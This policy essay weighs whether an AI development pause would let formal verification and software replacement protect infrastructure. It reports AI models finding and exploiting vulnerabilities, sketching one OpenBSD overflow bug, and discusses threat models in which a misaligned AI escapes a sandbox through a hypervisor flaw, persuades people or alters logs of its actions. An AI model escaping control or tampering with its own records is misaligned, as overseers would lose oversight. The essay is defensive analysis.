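The case against a pause is that AI is making proofs easier to write anyway. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6 with commercial models while the companies were racing one another, with no negotiated agreement, and ARIA gave up training its own models because the general ones were improving so quickly. But faster models do not speed up every part of the work. In xv6, the slowest part was working out what the specifications should be, and people also need time to review them. Attackers don't have to write or review specifications, and they would benefit from every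 new model. The best remaining argument for a pause is that it would give people time to decide what to prove and to check that they had proved it.

Whether a pause should wait for better models depends on what researchers want to verify. Models are already good enough for a kernel of a few thousand lines with experts in charge, so anyone who wants a pause for small verified cores, like those in HACMS and Amazon's servers, has little reason to delay it. For a program the size of KVM, the xv6 figures are encouraging but don't yet show that models are good enough. Someone who hopes to verify all of Linux would still have to wait for much stronger models and accept that attackers will have them too.

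## From proved components to replaced systems

Kaashoek and Zeldovich finished the xv6 proof in 102 days, but a verified kernel protects a hospital only after someone has installed it and switched off the old one. That work comes after the research, so it adds to the time a pause has to cover, and for some of the most important equipment it takes far longer than the proof.

### From a finished proof to a working installation

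Some verified components are easy to install because they do the same job as the part they replace. Mozilla first shipped verified code from HACL\* in Firefox 57 in November 2017, the same year HACL\*'s developers presented the library. Firefox updates itself, so users got the new code without doing anything. Amazon's customers get the isolation engine by renting a server with the right processor.

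A kernel such as seL4 is much harder to fit into a product. Engineers have to divide the product into compartments, adapt the drivers and decide which compartments may communicate, as the HACMS teams did. Speed can matter too. CompCert's 12% slowdown hardly matters in a thermostat, but a cloud company would need about 12% more servers to do the same work.

Regulated industries also require approval. Before the German engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen could use CompCert for the control software of emergency generators in nuclear power stations, it had to qualify the compiler under the industry's standards. Daniel Kästner and colleagues described that work in 2018, about ten years after CompCert's first release. US federal agencies need cryptographic software that NIST has validated. Validation often takes more than a year, and a significant change to the code can require another one. A proof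 doesn't exempt software from these requirements, although aviation standards have let manufacturers substitute formal proofs for some tests since 2011.

Then there is the equipment already in place. NIST's guide to industrial control systems gives their components a typical life of 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers. Suppose owners replace equipment only when it wears out, at a steady rate over a life of *L* years, and a verified replacement takes *c* years to build and certify. After *t* years, the share of installations that have it is

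(*t* − *c*) / *L*.

If a pause lasts five years, building and certifying the new systems takes three, and equipment lasts 15 years, 13% of the equipment would come due for replacement in the remaining two years. Owners can replace working equipment early, but a public utility would have to find the money, invite bids and shut down part of the plant while engineers swap the controllers.

### How memory-safe code spread through Android

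Google has published unusually good figures on how long a security improvement took to spread. In 2021 it began supporting Rust, a memory-safe language, for Android's system code. Its engineers wrote more and more of the new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old C and C++ alone. Memory-safety errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 35% in 2022, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022.

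Google is rich, controlled its own code and needed no regulator's approval, yet it took about six years to remove most of Android's memory-safety problem. Attackers used the errors that remained. In 2022, Google reported that memory-safety errors accounted for 78% of the Android vulnerabilities that it knew attackers had exploited in recent years. The figures also describe flaws in the code Google maintains, and a phone that no longer receives updates keeps the flaws it had.

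Improvements spread faster when fewer people have to act. In March 2024, Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's web traffic, reported that nearly 2% of its connections using the latest encryption protocol were protected against quantum computers. By October 2025, more than half of its traffic from human visitors was protected. A few browser makers had turned the protection on at one end of the connection, and Cloudflare had turned it on at the other. Verified components could plausibly spread through browsers and cloud servers during a pause of a year or two, but not through power stations.

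### What Claude Mythos Preview could do in April 2026

While owners wait for replacements, attackers keep targeting the old systems. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and, through Project Glasswing, gave it only to selected organizations so that they could secure important software first. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

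They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked the model to find a vulnerability. They started each agent on a different file, taking the files most likely to contain serious bugs first, and used a final agent to throw out trivial findings.

One of the flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It resembles the overflow that broke binary search. When packets go missing, the receiving computer reports which ranges of bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. To compare two 32-bit positions *a* and *b*, it computed *a* − *b* and checked the sign, which works only if they are less than 2³¹ apart. But OpenBSD never checked where a reported range started, so an attacker could place the start about 2³¹ away. The subtraction then overflowed, and the start seemed to lie both before the gap and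 after the last byte received. The kernel deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to it, and crashed. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

Mythos Preview improved even more at exploiting flaws. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, though the test left out the sandbox that normally surrounds the engine. One exploit that gave an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine took less than a day to develop and cost under $2,000.

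Mythos Preview also wrote an exploit without help when given a flaw's public identifier and the code change that fixed it. This work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Publishing a fix therefore puts everyone who installs it late at greater risk.

Outside evidence supports much of this. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

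They were less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organizations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so higher spending might explain the jump. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview also made five reports about curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, but only one was a vulnerability, and it was minor. Epoch AI thinks the main gain may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. That would still help a lot, because people have to check every report.

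### How many of the flaws people fixed

When Anthropic announced the model, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found. Anthropic (2026) has since tracked what happens to flaws that its models find in open-source software, and these are the totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
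| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, and some of those may be false alarms. Anthropic misses some fixes because maintainers do not always announce them.

The backlog is growing. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the figures from the end of August, when there were 26,153 candidates and 421 patches. Over roughly the next ten weeks, the models added about 11,800 candidates and maintainers added 208 patches. At that rate, maintainers would need about four years to patch the remaining flaws Anthropic has already reported.

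The flaws may be less serious than Anthropic's early announcements suggested. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity, who works for a security company, also noticed that Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202 fixes, while its dashboard showed 421. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), published on Schneier on Security, security expert Bruce Schneier found "something fishy" about the earlier data and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details.

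Still, few people doubt that maintainers are overloaded. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Organizations with their own engineers did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, and businesses scanning their own code with a publicly available Claude model patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic gave more organizations access to the project's model in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), but wider access does not increase the time volunteers have to write patches.

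### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In October, website owners had to quickly patch PHP, the programming language that runs some 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to help build working exploits for two flaws more than ten years old, together known as PHP2Shell. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, blames old technical debt.

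The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months secretly getting fixes to the largest web hosts before publishing them on 21 October. The secret mostly held, but Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports attempted attacks from 17 October and mass activity soon after the patches came out.

The first wave of attacks did little damage. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported millions of exploitation attempts by 22 October. German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed, yet Japanese banks went offline. Dozens of experts gave the same account in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026), and added that most published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. But by 28 October, attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked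 to the US government, according to *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026).

Patching worked reasonably well here because defenders had a head start of months, the flaws were hard to exploit, and a few hosting companies could protect a large share of websites at once. But many other sites have no official patch. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists fixes for PHP 8.2 to 8.5 but none for 8.1 or older, so owners of sites on those older versions have to upgrade, which may break their software.

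The fix also did not keep the attack route closed. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that reopened it. If something interrupts PHP while it overwrites a visitor's session data, an attacker who controls the new data may be able to run code on the server.

Under formal verification, any of the 2024 bugs that violated the specification would have blocked the proof, whether or not anyone could see how to exploit it. But a site still running PHP 8.1 would benefit only if its owner installed a verified version.

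### Patching, rewriting or proving

Rewriting old code in a memory-safe language is a compromise between patching it and proving it correct. The most ambitious plan is the "Great Refactor", which the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposed in 2025. A new research organization would use AI to translate 100 million lines of critical open-source code into Rust by 2030, with a budget of $100 million.

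| | Patching with AI | Rewriting in a memory-safe language | Full formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours to find a flaw, about two weeks to patch a serious one | 100 million lines by 2030, if the Great Refactor meets its target | 6,657 lines in 102 days, for xv6 |
| Cost | $10,000 to $20,000 to scan a large project, plus maintainers' time | $1 a line, if the Great Refactor keeps to its budget | About $20 a line for xv6, under $400 for seL4 |
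| What it removes | Flaws that somebody has found | Most memory-safety errors, found or not | Every violation of the specification |
| How long it lasts | Until the next flaw | As long as programmers avoid the language's unsafe features | As long as people update the proof with the code |

The xv6 figure assumes that an expert costs $250,000 a year. The Great Refactor's $100 million budget looks tight by comparison. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, it would pay for one hour of work per hundred lines, with nothing left for the AI or for persuading projects to adopt the new code.

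Google's experience also raises a doubt about rewriting everything. In 2024, its engineers Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert argued that code gets safer with age as people find its flaws, and estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. They therefore concentrated on writing new code in safe languages. The AI model Mythos Preview weakens their argument, because it found flaws that people had missed for 16 and 27 years. Translating old code into a safe language can also introduce mistakes, though mostly not memory errors.

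Rewriting software in a memory-safe language leaves gaps that proofs could close. Carlini and colleagues describe a memory error in a program that was written in such a language and runs virtual machines. These programs must control the hardware directly, so they contain sections where the language's protections are off, and the error was in one of those sections. It let a customer's virtual machine write to the host's memory, although the model failed to build a working exploit. Another flaw, in the encryption library wolfSSL, let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites. A Rust version could contain the same faulty check, but trying to prove that the library accepts only valid signatures would have exposed it.

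Rewriting code or proving it correct should leave owners needing fewer emergency updates than patching does, which matters most for equipment that can rarely go offline. For a short pause, patching is still the best use of most engineers' time because it protects existing systems soonest. Rewriting makes sense for code that handles data from untrusted sources, and proofs make sense for small parts that everything else relies on, such as the code that isolates virtual machines or checks signatures.

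### What a pause would do to attackers

A pause would stop frontier companies from giving attackers better tools, but attackers would keep the tools they have. Those tools can already find more flaws than maintainers can patch.

Even so, holding the models at one level would help defenders. A given model can probably find only so many flaws in a program, and once people have fixed them, an attacker with the same model has less to find. Curl may be close to that point, since its developers had already used several AI tools on it and Mythos Preview then found only one minor flaw. A stronger model can find flaws that earlier ones missed. The 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed were more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. During a pause, maintainers could work through their backlog without a stronger model adding to it, though programmers would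 keep introducing new flaws.

This benefit depends on whether the pause covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can remove the models' safeguards, and nobody can recall a downloaded copy. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average, down from about a year in its 2024 estimate. Both figures measure general ability, so the gap in hacking ability may differ.

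Suppose the lag is *G* months and a pause of *P* months stops only the companies at the frontier. If open-weight developers carry on at their usual pace, they catch up with the frozen frontier after *G* months and then pass it. The pause therefore delays attackers' best tools by at most

min(*P*, *G*) months.

With a three-month lag, a two-year pause would delay them by three months. The delay could be longer if open-weight developers learn from the frontier companies' models and slow down without new ones to copy.

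The same lag gives a rough date for when open-weight models would match Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April 2026, and open models follow the trend three months behind, they would match it around February 2027. Epoch AI's range for Mythos Preview's lead is 3 to 13 months, which puts the date between October 2026 and August 2027.

If a pause left out open-weight models, attackers would therefore get stronger models before most owners had replaced their systems. Browser makers and cloud companies might install existing verified components within a few months. But to protect power stations and hospitals, the pause would also have to stop the release of stronger open-weight models, including those from the Chinese companies that publish many of the best ones.

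## How much protection a given delay can buy

Even a pause that held back every developer, including those who publish open-weight models, would only provide time, and nobody knows how fast people could turn that time into protection. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both danger and delay without knowing how productive safety research is.

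The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model leaves out software flaws, and the protective research it covers is work on alignment, testing and interpretability (understanding what happens inside an AI system). It still gives a way to compare protection with time, and with one extra assumption it also gives a limit on how much secure infrastructure could contribute.

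### State hazard and step hazard

Hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The cumulative hazard *H* is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At a hazard of 0.01 a month, *H* is 0.12 after a year, and the probability is about 11%. A 75% probability corresponds to an *H* of 1.39.

Gan divides hazard into state hazard and step hazard. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it builds up every month the model exists. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it builds up with each gain in capability, however long that gain takes.

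A pause stops step hazard. State hazard continues, although it falls if researchers make existing models safer during the pause. Much of the danger from AI-driven cyberattacks is state hazard, since attackers would keep today's tools during a pause. Slowing down without stopping adds months of state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged, so it can do harm if nobody learns anything from the delay. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieved nothing, limiting capability research to about 8% of a lab's compute would raise the probability of catastrophe by five percentage points.

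### The equations

The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering (capability *F* = 0) to AI that beats top experts at almost all mental work (*F* = 1). At full speed this takes 18 months. The lab's compute *K* doubles every six months. Half of it goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

```
capability         dF/dt = φ(F) · √(x · K)
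safety knowledge   dS/dt = a · 0.086 · y(s)
                   where y(s) = ½ + ½ · √(s / 0.05)
hazard             λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)
```

In the first line, *x* is the share of compute that goes to capability research. Because of the square root, four times the compute only doubles the speed. The factor φ(*F*) represents AI's help with AI research. For the same compute, this help makes research ten times as fast at the end as at the start, so at full speed the second half of the capability gain takes only the last three months.

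Safety knowledge *S* grows with the share *s* of compute that goes to safety research. The productivity of that research, *a*, is unknown, but Gan assumes *a* = 1. With that value and the usual 5% share, each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Returns to compute diminish quickly. A lab that devoted all its compute to safety, 20 times the usual share, would learn only 2.74 times as fast.

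In the last line, *h* is state hazard and *k* is step hazard per unit of capability. A pause sets d*F*/d*t* to zero, which removes the second term. Knowledge reduces both terms in the same proportion.

### A 57-fold reduction in 30 months

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, which means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The regulator also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. Whether both promises can hold depends on a short calculation:

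1. The hazard must fall by a factor of 2.82 ÷ 0.0492 ≈ 57, which is about 5.8 halvings.
2. With all compute on safety, knowledge grows by 0.086 × 2.74 ≈ 0.236 a month. One halving needs ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so it takes 2.9 months.
3. All the halvings together take 17.2 months.
4. The time available is 30 months, made up of 18 months at full speed and 12 months of delay.
5. Productivity must therefore be at least 17.2 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.57 of the assumed value.

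The research would take at least 34 months at half the assumed productivity and 69 months at a quarter. A year's delay would not be enough in either case, however the lab arranged its work.

Productivity above 0.57 does not guarantee success, because a lab that spends all its compute on safety cannot develop anything. Gan therefore works out a feasible plan in which a lab spends 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late and puts all its spare compute into safety. This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. At that productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the basic scenario.

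Customers get no AI services for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of those services. If productivity is as high as Gan assumes, the lab can keep both promises after only 7.5 months of learning. Customers then lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the remaining risk is again 8%.

In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan estimates that moving compute from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. A pause should therefore get credit only for reducing the risk beyond what this reallocation could achieve.

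In the basic scenario, a 12-month pause that moves compute from capabilities to safety works best at the start, where it cuts the risk to 15%. A later pause works less well because the models in use are more dangerous by then and less development remains to protect. Starting at once would still be best even if safety research became three times as productive by the end. Waiting is noticeably better only if, in addition, half of what researchers learn early has stopped being useful by then, in which case the best start is around month nine.

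Proofs differ from alignment research in two ways that affect when to pause. A theorem about a kernel keeps its value when stronger models arrive, which favours an early pause. But verifying xv6 took about one-thirtieth as much labour per line as verifying seL4, so productivity can rise by far more than a factor of three, which favours waiting.

### What the numbers rest on

The 18 months, the 75% and the year that a rival would need are forecasters' judgements from Lifland and colleagues, who offered their risk figures "for the sake of example".

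The assumed productivity of safety research is the weakest input, because nobody has measured it. Gan derives it from a guess by Lifland and his colleagues that the probability of catastrophe might fall to about 40% if outside assessors enforced a limit on each company's risk. Gan treats that regime as if it were a 12-month pause at the start, with no growth in compute, and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for such a pause to have that effect. The threshold of 0.57 is a fraction of this calculated productivity.

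The same group has since criticized the regime behind the 40% figure. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Westover expects companies to carry on much as before, but with a stamp of approval. If he is right, the regime would achieve less than forecast, and the productivity that Gan derived from the forecast has little support.

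The starting risk has little effect on the threshold. Other forecasters have put the risk at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. When Gan used 25%, 10% and 5% instead of 75% and lowered the ceiling to match, the threshold stayed at 0.57. Doubling the length of the full-speed period lowered it only to 0.50.

It matters much more whether lessons from early models apply to later ones. If half the knowledge loses its value by the end, learning first and developing later needs a productivity of 1.07, more than Gan assumes.

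Gan also stops counting danger once AI reaches the final level, assuming that an AI still under control at that point can help align its successors. People who doubt that assumption will find the 8% too optimistic. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, call a one-year delay "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover" and would use the year to set up a longer-lasting policy.

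### What perfect infrastructure could remove

Gan's model has no separate place for software security, but it is easy to add one as an illustration. Suppose a share *q* of the hazard runs through software flaws, meaning that those catastrophes would not happen if the AI or its user had no flaw to exploit. Perfect infrastructure would remove that share and leave 1 − *q*, so the total hazard would fall by a factor of at most

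1 / (1 − *q*).

The table compares this with safety research at the productivity that Gan assumes, with all compute devoted to it.

| Share of hazard that runs through software flaws (*q*) | Largest reduction in total hazard | Halvings | Months of safety research with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11-fold | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 1.67-fold | 0.74 | 2.2 |
| 75% | 4-fold | 2 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10-fold | 3.3 | 9.8 |
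| 98.25% | 57-fold | 5.8 | 17.2 |

If *q* is 40%, perfect infrastructure would achieve less than one of the 5.8 halvings. Safety research would still have to reduce the hazard 34-fold, which would take at least 15 months, and the minimum productivity would drop only from 0.57 to 0.50. Infrastructure alone could achieve the whole 57-fold reduction only if *q* were above 98%.

This standard is demanding because Gan's final model is so dangerous. Cutting the hazard by 40% throughout would lower a 75% probability of catastrophe to 56%, and a 10% probability to about 6%. Most governments would consider either reduction well worth having.

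Real infrastructure would not be perfect, however. In the earlier example, owners replaced 13% of industrial equipment during a five-year pause. If that removed 13% of the software share, with *q* at 40%, the total hazard would fall by about 5%. Even that estimate may be too high, since attackers can target the machines that nobody has replaced.

### How large the software share could be

Nobody has measured *q*, and the arguments about its size conflict. The botnet that Amodei fears would depend heavily on software flaws, because rogue agents would need to break into millions of machines. An AI that escaped its sandbox through a hypervisor bug would also clearly depend on a software flaw.

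Yet Amodei says that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back. None of these factors involves flaws in other software. A misaligned AI might not need to break in anywhere if its developers had given it access to their code and data centres so that it could do their research. It could also persuade people to help it, as the callers did at Twitter. Stronger models would probably have more of these options, in which case *q* would fall as capability rises.

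The same catastrophe can count towards more than one share. Suppose a takeover requires both a misaligned model and a flaw that lets it escape. Either good alignment or a sandbox proved secure would prevent the takeover, so it counts towards both *q* and the share that alignment research could remove. *q* could therefore be large even if almost all the danger comes from misalignment.

For loss of control, *q* still seems unlikely to exceed 98%, because persuasion and legitimate access would together have to account for less than 2% of the hazard. For an AI-driven attack on the power grid or the banks, *q* should be much higher, but stolen passwords also limit it. If they account for 5% of the hazard, perfect software can reduce the hazard at most 20-fold.

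The bound assumes that infrastructure affects only the software share, but infrastructure may also help by preventing theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing model weights. Westover adds that thieves could use a company's algorithmic discoveries to cause harm even if the company never builds a dangerous model. Verified servers would block some of the ways to steal weights and discoveries.

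Preventing theft could also allow a longer delay. Lifland and colleagues suggest that slowing AI progress while rushing to improve security might leave the United States with a larger lead over China when superhuman AI arrives. In the calculation above, extending the permitted delay from 12 months to 18 would lower the minimum productivity from 0.57 to 17.2 ÷ 36 ≈ 0.48, slightly below the minimum that perfect infrastructure achieves directly when *q* is 40%.

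Safety research might go faster on secure computers. Researchers could study a misaligned model more closely if they trusted the sandbox around it, and a verified kernel could stop the model from altering the records of its actions. Either would raise *a*, the productivity of safety research, which matters more in Gan's model than anything else a regulator could change. It is an open question how much more a sandbox proved secure would help than a carefully tested one.

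### Compute overhang

The compute overhang, meaning the extra chips that accumulate during a pause, can either make the restart safer or cancel much of the delay.

In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year. A lab that normally spends half of its compute on capability research would have four times as much compute after a 12-month pause. It could therefore follow its original path, exactly a year late, with one-eighth of its compute:

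½ × *K* = ⅛ × 4*K*.

This is why the plan of learning first works as well as it does. After the pause, seven-eighths of the lab's compute is free for safety research or customers, and development is no slower than it would have been. Some of that compute could also run AI agents that write proofs, although the xv6 work suggests that the lab would run out of experts' time before it ran out of compute.

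But a lab eager to catch up would go back to spending half. It would then have four times the research compute it originally had at the same stage, and would at first progress twice as fast. Gan calculates that after a 12-month pause at the start, such a lab would reach the final level of capability only 5.2 months late.

In the earlier inequality, *P* is the delay in the arrival of dangerous AI, and this delay can be much shorter than the pause. Suppose that AI able to overwhelm today's infrastructure is 18 months away and a verified replacement will take 24 months. A 12-month pause would leave six months to spare if it delayed the AI by the full 12 months. But if the labs rebound at full speed, the AI arrives after about 23 months, roughly a month before the replacement is ready.

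A rebound does not necessarily make loss of control more likely. State hazard builds up with time, so a lab that passes quickly through the most dangerous levels accumulates less of it. This is why a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if nobody learns anything during it. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the probability, because the lab spends those 12 months with a more dangerous model.

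This benefit depends on the assumption that each step is equally dangerous no matter how fast the lab takes it. That is doubtful, because faster progress would give researchers less time to notice that a new model was misbehaving. Lifland and his colleagues worry more about the rebound and compare the unused compute to "dry tinder" that could lead to a very fast takeoff once an international agreement ends.

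The overhang also strains the agreement while it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates that two years of growing compute would cut the time a trailing country needs to catch up with a paused leader from 12 months to under six. Other countries would then have less time to react to a secret breach.

Both effects depend on compute continuing to grow. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay against pausing, wolajacy (2026) predicts that a pause would frighten investors and probably cause an "AI winter". There would then be little overhang, and stronger AI would arrive much later than the pause's planners intended. People who want time to replace old infrastructure might welcome this, while wolajacy fears that superintelligence would never arrive. But safety researchers would lose the extra compute that makes Gan's plan work so well, and funding for verification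 might disappear too.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers halting AI development and resuming later in a worse position a blunder, and prefers to adjust the speed of development. Whether an overhang makes the position worse depends largely on the rules for restarting. For example, a limit of one-eighth on capability research would preserve the full 12 months of delay in Gan's scenario, but someone would have to enforce it against companies with a lot of idle hardware.

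Milder measures can also delay AI for longer or shorter than their official length. Lifland estimates that the waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, because it would apply to each successive model. Postponing a single large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly low. Larsen and Dean expect that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay AI by about a year. Of these measures, only the cap comes close to the 12 months in Gan's calculation.

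## Who would pay for the research

These delays would produce proofs only if somebody paid people to write them. At xv6's rate of about $20 a line, verifying 100,000 lines of code in small, separate components would cost only about $2 million. But companies rarely pay for such work, and most of their reasons would still apply during a pause.

### Why the market underfunds proofs

Suppose 10,000 companies use the same free encryption library, and verifying it with a proof would cost $2 million and save each company $1,000 in expected losses. The proof is worth $10 million to the companies together, but none would spend $2 million to save $1,000. Each would rather wait for another to pay, since everyone can use the verified library afterwards.

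Buyers also struggle to tell secure products from insecure ones. In a 1970 paper about used cars, the economist George Akerlof showed that buyers who cannot judge quality will pay only for average quality, which drives the better sellers out of the market. The National Academies' 1991 chapter *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well* describes much the same problem in computing. A company that introduced a secure product could charge extra for only a year or two, because customers then expected the feature in every product. Products without an official security rating sold about as well as they would have with one.

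A machine-checked proof should make security easier for a buyer to see, because anyone can rerun the checker. But the buyer, or someone the buyer trusts, must also read the specification, which can be thousands of lines long.

Software makers seldom pay for the damage that flaws in their products cause, since their licences usually disclaim liability. The European Union is starting to change this with its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. However, the directive compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a hospital that has to close for a week after an attack cannot use it to recover the lost income.

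The research also takes longer to pay off than most companies will wait. HACMS ended in 2017, and in 2025 DARPA was still offering defence contractors seed money to try the tools. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, expects a similar problem in protecting AI infrastructure from hostile states. That work probably needs several years of research, and companies may not coordinate on it without a clear sign that somebody will buy the results.

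Amazon is an exception because it gets much of the benefit of the proof. It wrote its isolation engine for its own servers, and it would lose customers if one of them could read another's data. Investors will also fund proof tools that can be sold. Harmonic, a start-up whose AI writes proofs in Lean, raised $120 million in November 2025. The shortage of money is worst for free shared libraries and for equipment with many small buyers.

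### The Orange Book and its missing customers

The US government once tried to create a market for highly secure computers. In August 1983, it published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for rating computer security. Its seven ratings ran from D, for minimal protection, to A1, which required a formally verified design.

Systems rated B1 or higher had to enforce mandatory access controls. Normally, the owner of a file decides who may read it. Under mandatory controls, a program that has read secret data cannot write it anywhere people without clearance could see it, even if the owner would allow it. Lipner, who reviewed the criteria before they were published, recalls in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) that the government's evaluators expected manufacturers to start at C2, move quickly to B1 and then build the more secure systems that customers would demand.

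The expected demand for high-security systems did not appear. Evaluators completed 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, counting new versions of a product separately. Only 15 of these were at B2 or above, including four at A1. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 for lack of a market. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system and then gave it to a consulting company.

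Government agencies were unreliable customers too. The National Academies committee examined 30 government requests for bids from 1989, and five of them included no security requirements. Agencies that nominally had to buy rated products often bought whatever was available and worked with their existing machines. Ratings also came slowly, sometimes after newer technology had replaced the product.

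Sales picked up where the government made rated systems mandatory. In 1987, a new policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2-rated systems by 1992. Most major manufacturers then sought that rating, but they had little reason to seek a higher one.

A programme for secure telephones went better. The National Security Agency involved manufacturers in designing the STU-III telephone, and three of them developed products. In 1990, the Defense Department bought several thousand of the phones, most of them to lend to its contractors. The price of a secure telephone fell from over $10,000 to about $2,000.

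The Orange Book is imperfect evidence about demand for proofs, because buyers may have objected mainly to the mandatory controls. In a Navy experiment, a message system that enforced them was almost unusable. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Computer Security and the U.S. Military*, add that eliminating covert channels, the indirect routes by which secrets leak, was impractical. By the late 1990s, it was clear that rated products withstood attacks no better than unrated ones, though most had ratings that required no formal verification.

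Still, the history suggests a government that paid for proofs during a pause would also have to promise to buy the verified products. Kraprayoon recommends advance market commitments, in which a government agrees to buy something before anyone has developed it. The US Senate Armed Services Committee has taken a smaller step by instructing the defence secretary to plan how DARPA's formal methods research will move into production (quoted in Shull 2026).

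### Current funding

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme includes £20 million for teams that use AI and formal methods to secure important software. According to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the teams work in eight-week sprints, and an independent red team attacks what they produce in each sprint. Applicants had to explain how their system would reach the people who need it.

DARPA's current programmes include PROVERS, which aims to make proof tools usable by ordinary engineers, and TRACTOR, which translates C into Rust. HigherGov lists both in a DARPA budget line for defence research. The agency also pays to get finished tools into use. Its first "Capstone" project is on the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper drone, and MeriTalk reports that each Capstone project will run for about 24 months. DARPA also plans an "Accelerator" to support smaller, 18-month projects with defence contractors.

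The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for university research, including through a programme called Formal Methods in the Field. The NSF's budget has become hard to predict. For fiscal 2026, the administration requested $3.9 billion, a cut of 56.9% (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but Congress cut the budget by only 3% (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*).

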